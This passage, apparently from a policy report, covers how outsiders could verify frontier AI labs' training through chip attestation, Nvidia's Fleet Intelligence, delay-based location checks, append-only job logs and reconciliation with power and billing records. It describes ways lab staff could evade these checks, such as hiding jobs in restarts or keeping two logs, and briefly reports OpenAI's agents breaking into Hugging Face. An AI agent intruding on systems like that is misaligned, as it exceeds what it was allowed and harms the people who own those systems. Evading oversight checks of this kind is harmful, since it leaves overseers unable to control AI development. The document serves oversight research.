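| Attesting a processor and one GPU | Full sequence in about 1.2 seconds, with some checks skipped | Yes, including from large cloud companies | Untested across a whole cluster |
| Protected training on one server | Models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s | Yes | Large enough for some post-training, far too small for pre-training |
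| Signed record of data, settings and finished model | Full training of a 124-million-parameter model, fine-tuning of models up to 8 billion | No, research prototype | Untested |
| Spot checks on ordinary GPUs | Fine-tuning and private training | Protected processors are on sale, but the checking software is a research prototype | Untested |
| Protected training across a rack | No measurements in the studies above | Advertised by Nvidia for Vera Rubin | Untested |
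| Protected training across many servers | No measurements in the studies above | Current Nvidia GPUs block the usual fast connection | Untested |
| Resistance to an owner with physical access | Researchers have broken some trusted hardware | No product can be assumed to provide it | Untested |

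## Systems in service: chip attestation when the lab owns its computers

When a lab does its sensitive post-training in its own data centre, a monitor can't rely on a second company that controls the building, as it could if the lab rented the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud providers' billing and usage records as ready to use for monitoring now, but notes that they don't cover computers on a company's own premises. The chipmaker is then the main outsider with some technical control over the machines. Since December 2025, Nvidia has had a service that uses this control to check where its chips are and what firmware they run.

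### Who owns the computers

At the end of 2025, two of the leading American labs rented nearly all their computing power, and three mostly ran their own.

| Lab | Main source of computing power, end of 2025 | Main training chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google | Amazon, Google, Nvidia |
| Google | Its own data centres | Google |
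| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some rented capacity | Nvidia |
| xAI | Its own site in Memphis, Tennessee | Nvidia |

Some of this may already have changed, because labs sign large computing contracts every few months. Both labs that rented were also moving towards more control over their computing. In late 2025 OpenAI announced that it was designing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic announced plans for data centres built to its own requirements.

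An outsider's options depend more on who operates the machines than on who owns them. In a managed cloud, the provider owns the building and the chips and runs the software underneath the lab's, so it can measure, refuse or log jobs. If a lab installs its own chips in a leased building, the landlord controls only physical access, cooling and electricity. The landlord can read the power meter and end the lease, but has no software on the machines.

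Landlords sometimes end leases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. In April 2026 its landlord in Malaysia terminated its contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Ending a lease is an even blunter penalty than suspending a cloud account, because the lab must move its machines before using them again.

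Some labs operate machines or buildings that belong to investors. Meta leases a very large data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture owned mostly by funds that Blue Owl Capital manages. In 2025 xAI reportedly arranged for a separate investment vehicle to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to the lab. Such an investor might be able to take back its property if the lab stopped paying, but it would know almost nothing about the lab's training jobs.

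### What the chipmaker keeps after the sale

A lab that buys Nvidia chips still needs Nvidia for attestation. Nvidia certifies the key in each recent data-centre GPU, signs the firmware the chip will load, and publishes the values a verifier compares with the chip's measurements. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would still compute, but a monitor would no longer accept its reports.

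Nvidia can also set conditions on future purchases. Labs need new chips every year or two, and Nvidia influences who gets them first, for example by giving its official cloud partners preferred access. It can stop deliveries too. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* says that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as US export controls tightened.

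Nvidia's influence over chips it has already delivered is less certain. In June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled Nvidia chips could not function without continuing support. But Bloomberg later found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. This suggests that some buyers expect to manage without official support, though it doesn't show how well the servers ran. A lab willing to keep old firmware and risk losing its next order could probably defy Nvidia for some time.

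Google doesn't have even this outside supplier, because it designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and decides which firmware they accept. If it used them to attest its own training, an outsider would have only Google's word that the keys were genuine and the reference values correct. An independent body could in principle install its own keys during manufacturing, but no such arrangement is publicly known. When Anthropic rents TPUs, Google is an outsider, but it is both the chipmaker and the compute provider, so a monitor could not use one to check the other.

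### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. In a technical post, Nvidia describes the agent as open source and read-only, so it collects data but does not change the machine's settings. The agent sends measurements such as power, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory bandwidth and hardware errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Operators mainly use these to find failing or underused chips.

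The service also performs a limited form of remote attestation. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects signed measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values created when Nvidia built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. H100s and other Hopper chips support only the monitoring.

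Passing attestation shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but not what it is computing. The power and usage figures could give some indication of the workload, because they resemble the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. But Nvidia mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements, so a lab could falsify the other figures, as it could on a bare-metal lease.

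Another limitation of Fleet Intelligence attestation is that it applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode, according to a copy of Nvidia's installation guide. A lab that trained in confidential-computing mode would need the separate sequence described in the previous section, with a monitor to check the results.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Satellite positioning works badly in data centres, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses the speed of light instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

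maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying a reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Each landmark's reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and with several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

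The time the chip takes to sign its reply also matters, because each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. The attestation sequence that Schambach and colleagues measured took more than a second, far too long to locate a chip on Earth. A location check needs a much faster reply, or a reliable minimum signing time that the verifier can subtract. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could place a small computer near the landmark to answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away.

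The method is cheap. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100 chips used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

Nvidia's version checks location by measuring the delay to servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World. PC Guide reports that its accuracy is said to be similar to estimating a computer's location from its internet address. This may be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a training monitor would often need to distinguish buildings in the same area, such as a rented data centre and the lab's own site 20 kilometres away. The difference in round-trip time could be as little as 0.13 milliseconds, which normal variation in network traffic could easily hide.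 A landmark server inside the rented building would improve the check, but the monitor would still need a very fast signed reply.

### The November 2026 requirement

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia then began tying commercial benefits to it. According to Tom's Hardware, a cloud company in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol before it could become an official Nvidia partner.

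On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the US to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is about as many chips as a single owner has in Shavit's example. The figure doesn't separate chips that can use attestation from older ones that cannot.

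Customers have a strong reason to comply if they need more chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if promising to do so helped it get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new US rules would slow business with honest customers.

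The announcement left out much of what would make the requirement effective. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no enforcement procedure or penalty for a company that refuses.

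### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require checks on exported chips by law. Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

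The Chip Security Act is less strict than its name suggests. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. A location check based on signal delay would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or a remote shut-off, and that the department can waive some of the rules if they threaten American competitiveness. Chipmakers would also have to report credible evidence of diversion.

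Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Visits to a lab's data centre would have the same weakness, and executives could also have the software on a few machines restored in advance.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for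 coarse checks like those in Fleet Intelligence.

### From smuggling to training rules

Nvidia's requirement is good evidence that a chipmaker can make attestation of a chip's identity and location a condition of doing business. Neither the requirement nor the Act covers what a lab trains. Both are aimed at chips abroad, so they do not apply to an American lab's data centre in Texas or Tennessee. Nvidia's requirement also covers cloud companies, not labs that run their own machines.

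A lab could still voluntarily use Fleet Intelligence to give a monitor an inventory, since its reports list a customer's GPUs and their integrity status. If Nvidia also told the monitor how many chips it had sold to the lab, the monitor could see how many were missing from the reports. This would be a small version of Shavit's chip directory and would help detect undeclared computers. It would not cover second-hand chips, chips from other makers, or machines rented through another company.

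The chipmaker's own count may not be enough. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but American and Singaporean investigators have been examining Megaspeed for more than a year. Until they finish, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's count was right. A monitor would therefore want to inspect some chips itself, as Shavit proposed.

To control training content, a monitor would also need the attested training program and the checkpoint keys described earlier. Nvidia would only have to confirm that the chips and their firmware were genuine, not decide which datasets are acceptable.

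### Dependence on one company

Even a verifier run by another company may depend on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service checks Intel processors itself but forwards the evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error instead of the signed token that a monitor would need before releasing a key. An outage at Nvidia could therefore stop a lab's approved training, and after a few outages the lab would have a good argument for an emergency bypass.

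A monitor could avoid outages by running its own verifier with saved copies of Nvidia's certificates and reference values, though it would then learn about revoked certificates later. The monitor would still have to trust the firmware. If Nvidia signed a version with a hidden weakness, whether by mistake or as a favour to a large customer, every verifier would accept it. Independent review of the firmware would reduce this risk, but Nvidia would have to let reviewers see the code.

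Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, so the officer can raise problems with the board directly. But Nvidia can change this arrangement as easily as a lab can reorganise its safety team.

### Fears of a remote shut-off

Foreign customers worry that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, and the delay method doesn't require the ability to do so.

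A monitor can enforce a training rule without shutting off chips if it can withhold the key to a checkpoint. The chips keep working, and the lab loses access only to that model. Customers should find this easier to accept than a shut-off, and an attacker who stole the monitor's key couldn't use it to disable data centres around the world. But the lab could still train a new model from scratch.

Stopping that would require limits in the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip to count down a permitted amount of computation. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips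 to be in use. The issuer could halt the chips by not renewing their permits, as with the expiring licences that Petrie and Aarne suggest, and customers fear this kind of remote shut-off.

### Bargaining power

Nvidia has less power over a frontier lab than over a small cloud company in Malaysia. A lab may order chips worth billions of dollars, and it can threaten to buy more from AMD, rent from Google or Amazon, or design its own. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it shares in their commercial success. Nvidia would have to risk sales and investments to enforce a rule that the lab's leaders wanted to drop.

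Nvidia's recent record suggests that it acts on controls mainly under government pressure. According to Eastland, it led the lobbying in 2025 against a bill that would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. Bloomberg described the November announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The announcement came the day before Huang was due to face questions from Congress about chips in China. No comparable pressure exists for rules on how an American lab trains its models.

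Nvidia would find it easier to apply such a condition if all its large customers faced it at once, for example under a federal law, because no lab could then gain an advantage by refusing. However, a law that covered only Nvidia would push labs towards other chips.

### Idle and disconnected chips

A chip that is switched off cannot reply to a location check, and chips can be offline for innocent reasons, such as faults, repairs or being kept as spares. If 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster were offline on a normal day, 1,000 chips would not reply, and the small fine-tuning job described earlier needs only eight.

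Daily checks also leave gaps long enough for many such jobs. If the lab's staff found a way to load unapproved firmware, they could run a job and restore the approved version before the next measurement. Checks at random times would be harder to evade, but an operator who controls the agent could delay its response until the job finished.

A lab may also disconnect its most sensitive cluster from the internet to protect the weights from theft. The agent then could not send its reports to Nvidia. A monitor could place its own landmark and verifier inside the building and allow only short signed results to leave. The lab would have to let the monitor's staff in to maintain the equipment, and someone would need to check that executives had not moved or replaced it.

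If a chip went silent for a long time, the monitor could treat that as a failed check and withhold further checkpoint keys until someone had inspected the chip. Withholding keys would not stop a chip that already holds decrypted weights from using them, unless the protected program deletes the weights when its permission expires.

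## Audit practice: keeping training job logs outside the lab

Attestation and location checks describe chips at particular moments. To learn what a lab did with its chips over several months, an outsider needs the job log, in a form that the lab's leaders cannot secretly edit. A job log contains much less than a training transcript because it has to identify every job but doesn't need enough detail for anyone to repeat one.

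### What to record

Ordinary scheduling software already records who asked for which machines and when. Enforcing training-integrity rules also requires logging what went into each job, what came out and who approved the job.

| Field | What an outsider can check | What a competitor could learn | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Whether this person had permission | Little, apart from staff names | Staff number, with names in sealed storage |
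| Start, end and chips used | Whether the job matches the provider's records | The size of each run, and roughly the size of the model | Exact figures for the custodian only |
| Code and settings | Whether reviewers approved this version | Training methods | Hash |
| Data, including tasks and scoring systems | Whether each item is on the approved list | Where the data came from and in what proportions | Hash |
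| Starting weights and any adapter | Which model the job changed | Which lines of research the lab is continuing | Hash |
| Output checkpoints | Where a released model came from | The same | Hash |
| Approvals | Whether the right people signed for this exact job | Little | Digital signatures |

If an automated system launched the job, the entry should name the person or standing permission that authorized the job. Each approval should cover all the hashes in the entry. The lab should send the entry when the job starts and complete it when the job ends. If the lab sent entries only after jobs ended, its leaders could look at the result before deciding whether to report the job.

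The two fields for weights show which jobs started from the output of earlier jobs, much like the chain of transcripts described earlier. A starting checkpoint that no logged job produced is evidence that the lab trained something without logging it.

Labs consider much of the information in training job logs secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. When METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. A readable job log would contain much of the same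 kind of information.

A hash hides a value only if nobody can guess that value. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of data changes the weights, might have only a few thousand plausible values, so anyone who saw its hash could hash each one and look for a match. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it and giving that number only to people entitled to check the file. It should reuse the number whenever it hashes the same file, because otherwise the custodian could not see that one job started from another's output.

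A hash is also of little use to an investigator if the lab has deleted the file. The custodian therefore needs encrypted copies of the most important files, which it can open only under agreed conditions. Post-training data is small enough for this. Even the 16 million long answers in the reinforcement learning example would come to about 640 gigabytes of text, which fits on one ordinary drive. Checkpoints are much larger, so the custodian might keep only those of released models. Lab leadership must not hold the only key to the encrypted copies, because destroying it would make them unreadable.

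### An append-only log with four entries

People can add to an append-only log but cannot change its existing entries without being caught. The usual design is the Merkle tree described earlier, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The custodian keeps each root it receives.

Suppose a log has entries A, B, C and D, whose hashes are 17, 42, 8 and 65. In this toy version, the program combines two hashes by multiplying the first by three, adding the second and keeping the last two digits:

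- A and B: 3 × 17 + 42 = 93
- C and D: 3 × 8 + 65 = 89
- root: 3 × 93 + 89 = 368, which leaves 68

If the lab later alters B so that its hash becomes 43, the first pair gives 94 and the root becomes 71. If the lab deletes B, the program combines A with C to get 59, then combines that with D's hash to get a root of 42. Neither root matches the 68 the custodian has on file. A cheat could easily find other numbers that give 68 with this arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with a real hash function.

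The custodian can also check that the lab has only added entries to the log. When the log contained just A and B, its root was 93. After adding C and D, the lab sends the custodian the hash of the new pair, 89. The custodian combines 93 with 89 and gets the new root, 68, which confirms that the first two entries are unchanged. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million entries, the lab needs to supply only about 20 neighbouring hashes, so the custodian doesn't have to read most of the log.

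These checks don't stop the lab from keeping two logs. Suppose a keyholder releases a checkpoint only for jobs in the log, and an auditor reviews the jobs afterwards. The lab could show the keyholder the real entry D and show the auditor a harmless substitute with the hash 66. The keyholder would receive the root 68 and the auditor 69. Each would see a log that only grows and passes every test. They would discover the fraud only by comparing roots directly, because a lab that carried their messages could alter them. Comparing takes very little effort, since in practice a root is usually 32 bytes long.

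### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs of this kind. Certificate authorities issue each secure website a certificate, a file that links the site to a cryptographic key. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public append-only logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to publishing the certificate, normally within 24 hours. Google's Chrome browser began requiring receipts for new certificates in 2018, and Apple's Safari soon did the same.

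Outsiders have used the logs to find errors that a company left out of its own account. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec's first report listed 23 improper test certificates. Google's staff found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing websites and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

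Anyone can read certificate logs, and website owners have their own reasons to check them for false certificates in their names. A training log would lack both advantages. A lab would let only a few people see its job log, so fewer people would notice anything odd.

Accidents can also look like tampering. In 2021 a flipped bit in a log run by the company DigiCert produced a root that didn't match the entries, and DigiCert had to stop adding to that log. Websites kept working because Chrome requires receipts from at least two logs. A training log would need a similar backup. Otherwise the lab would have to stop work after a harmless fault, and its leaders would have a good excuse to ignore the next alarm.

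### Jobs that nobody logs

A hash tree can show that nobody has removed an entry from a log, but it can't reveal a job that was never logged. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless. A training log can work the same way if each job needs something that an outsider provides only in exchange for a receipt showing that the job was logged. The outsider might be a keyholder who decrypts the starting checkpoint or a compute provider that starts the machines.

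The log is fairly complete for jobs that start from an encrypted frontier checkpoint, but not for jobs that start from an old unencrypted copy, a published model or random initial weights.

The lab's collector, the software that sends entries to the custodian, should also send a signed entry at fixed intervals, even when no job has started. Otherwise the custodian could not tell whether no jobs had started or someone had switched the collector off.

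### Checking the log against other records

Anyone who runs an unlogged job still uses chips, electricity and network capacity, and other people may have records of these.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | The lab, or the provider in a managed service | Jobs missing from the log | Work that someone starts by logging in to a machine directly |
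| Billed chip-hours | Compute provider | Machines the lab did not declare | Whether a reserved machine was busy or idle |
| Power use | Provider, landlord or electricity company | Machines working when the log shows them idle | Unlogged work during a logged job |
| Network and storage traffic | Provider | A machine that loaded a checkpoint without a matching entry | Weights already on the machine |

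Reconciliation means subtracting everything the lab can account for:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − logged jobs − confirmed idle and repair time

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If logged jobs account for 90% of them and idle and faulty machines for 9%, the remaining 1% is unexplained. That is 24,000 chip-hours a day, enough to run more than 8,000 of the small fine-tuning jobs described earlier or to keep the large reinforcement learning job running. Reducing the unexplained share to 0.01% would still leave room for about 80 small jobs a day. Ruling out even one would require totals accurate to about one part in 800,000. The 1% is only an illustration, because no frontier lab appears to have published its unexplained share.

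Comparing power readings with the log works much better server by server. If the provider measured each server's power once a minute, the small fine-tuning job would produce about 22 high readings in a row from a server that the log lists as idle. A meter for the whole building would not reveal the job, which needs only 11 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would draw 140 megawatts, so a meter accurate to 0.5% could be wrong by 700 kilowatts, enough to power 500 chips.

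An executive might hide a small job within a logged one. A run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If the auditor allows 2% for crashes and restarts, those 432,000 chip-hours could hide nearly 150,000 jobs of about three chip-hours each. The auditor can ask the lab to log each restart and save regular checkpoints, so that a long pause in training stands out. An attested training program would be stronger evidence, because it could show that the machine was running nothing else.

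Reconciliation is weakest when the lab owns the building, because the lab then holds the scheduler, network and machine-level power records. The electricity company knows only the site's total power use. An outside monitor would need its own meters on individual servers or small groups of servers, and permission to maintain those meters.

Innocent mismatches would be common. If one server in 500 had an unexplained reading on a given day, a cluster of 12,500 servers would produce 25 queries a day. Software can find the mismatches, but a person has to judge the explanations, and executives could use any excuse the auditor routinely accepts. The auditor should therefore inspect a random sample of the machines whose explanations it has accepted.

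Outside reviewers can quickly run out of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A job log with fixed fields is easier to check than long transcripts of what AI agents did, because ordinary software can match hashes and times exactly. But the questions that software can't settle would still need human judgement, which was scarce in this investigation.

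### Who should hold the log

| Custodian | Who operates the collector | Who can interrupt it | Who reads the records | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The provider, on its own machines | The provider, or the lab by moving elsewhere | The provider's staff, within the contract | The provider can ask questions, withhold capacity or suspend the account |
| Auditor | The auditor, with access that the lab grants | The lab, by ending access | The audit team | The auditor reports it and may refuse to approve the lab's claims |
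| Regulator | Usually the lab, under a legal duty | The lab by breaking the law, or the government by changing it | Officials, and courts in a dispute | The regulator can investigate, fine the lab or order it to stop |
| Escrow agent | The lab or provider, which sends sealed files | The sender, though the agent would notice | Nobody until an agreed event | The agent releases the files to the people named in the contract |

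A compute provider is the best party to collect training job logs because it already measures the machines and can withhold them from the lab. It is less suited to reading the logs because it might learn a customer's research plans while its parent company builds competing models, as Google does while renting chips to Anthropic. The provider also earns money from the lab and might collude with it.

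An auditor has more of the skills needed to judge an unusual training job, but usually has no power to stop one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving boards and company executives the full audit report, while outsiders may get a redacted version. That is sensible when the auditor has found a bug. But if the auditor suspects the chief executive of breaking the rules, it needs permission to go first to the independent directors or a regulator.

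A regulator is the hardest custodian for the lab to dismiss. But if officials could read a complete log of every frontier lab's training, spies would want to steal it and a hostile government could misuse it. The regulator could instead receive only the daily root, which reveals nothing about the jobs, and demand the underlying entries when it had legal grounds.

Escrow agents already hold software companies' source code and release it to customers if, for example, the company goes bankrupt. An escrow agent doesn't have to understand AI training to hold training logs, but it won't notice if a sealed file contains nonsense, so someone else has to open a random sample now and then.

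Dividing the work would avoid the worst of these weaknesses. The provider would collect the entries and machine measurements, an auditor would compare them, an escrow agent would hold the sealed files, and the regulator would keep a second copy of the roots. If the auditor found a mismatch, the keyholders would withhold further checkpoint keys until the lab explained it. If the lab had its own data centre, the auditor would also have to run the collector, and the lab could lock the auditor out of the building. The contract should treat a lockout as a mismatch.

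### Outside access in 2025 and 2026

METR has had some of the deepest access of any private outsider. In the year to October 2026, it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could start operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR did not use the pilot to check whether executives followed training rules.

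The companies kept a lot of control. A company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. A custodian of job logs would instead have to announce when a lab stops sending entries.

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. It calls for auditors to have secure access to training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. It grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

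- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more access to non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

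A secret order from a chief executive is a form of deception, so an audit at the levels available today could not rule it out. A job log that auditors reconcile against independent records could help audits reach the higher levels. It would also support another of the proposal's recommendations, that an audit's findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. For example, a new training job on an audited model could trigger another review.

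In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies and other major labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see.

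Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. An auditor could still reconcile a job log under those terms if the log recorded the architecture only as a hash.

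On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access varies with the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

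Two of these assessments examine records close to those that matter for training rules. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to its checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and the results of monitoring for misbehaviour. Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. It will see selected training data and records of interventions in training. Both can find problems in the runs they examine, but an unapproved job would not be among those runs. thezvi also notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

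Staff might know about an unlogged job, so private conversations with them would partly make up for an incomplete log. OpenAI limits these conversations. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An engineer would probably be reluctant to report an executive with the company taking part.

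### Proposals to audit compute allocation

Some proposals would have auditors account for all of a lab's computing power for a different purpose. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests slowing AI development by requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, on running models for outside customers. Another 25% might go to safety research, with labs required to publish most of the code and results. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares and see the full records of the safety work, including any parts the lab could keep private.

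Such auditors would need much of the system described above, including a count of the chips and a record of what each one was doing. But they could tolerate larger errors, because a lab that used 69% of its compute for customers instead of 70% would hardly change the pace of development. The remaining 5% would be available for developing more capable models. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5% is enough to run about 40,000 small fine-tuning jobs a day on 5,000 chips. A lab could therefore meet its quotas exactly and still break its training-integrity rules. The same log could be used to check both the quotas and the rules if it recorded individual jobs as well as totals.

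AI Futures Project also suggests that, if penalties were harsh enough, whistleblower interviews and legal protections might suffice to verify the shares. This is plausible for a quota, since many employees would notice if a lab moved a tenth of its chips from customers to training, but far fewer people would know about a job on eight chips.

### Whether anyone holds such logs now

As of early December 2026, no outside organisation is publicly known to hold a continuous log of a frontier lab's training jobs. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see some of the same records as employees, but Anthropic keeps the records and controls access to them. METR will see records of one run at OpenAI. The closest equivalent to a continuous outside log is the compute providers' billing and usage data, which doesn't cover the contents of the jobs or who approved them.

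## Economic theory and field experiments: collusion between lab and compute provider

A compute provider's billing and usage records help enforce training rules only if the provider is willing to use them against its own customer. The provider might accept something in return for silence, or might not want to upset a company that pays it billions of dollars a year. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and a field experiment on pollution auditors in India tested several remedies together.

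### Principal, supervisor and agent

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed an organisation in which a principal cannot observe an agent's work well and so relies on a supervisor who can. The agent may offer the supervisor a share of the gains from cheating in return for a clean report. In the 1985 working-paper version, Tirole argued that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and communication within the organisation.

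Here the agent is the lab's leadership, the supervisor is the compute provider, and the principal is harder to identify. If the lab's executives adopted a rule and asked the provider to enforce it, they are both principal and agent, and they can cancel the request without bribing anyone. Collusion is possible only when someone else has a right to insist on the rule, such as independent directors, a regulator, or a monitor that has signed a training control agreement on the public's behalf. No frontier lab appears to have given an outsider such a right over individual training jobs.

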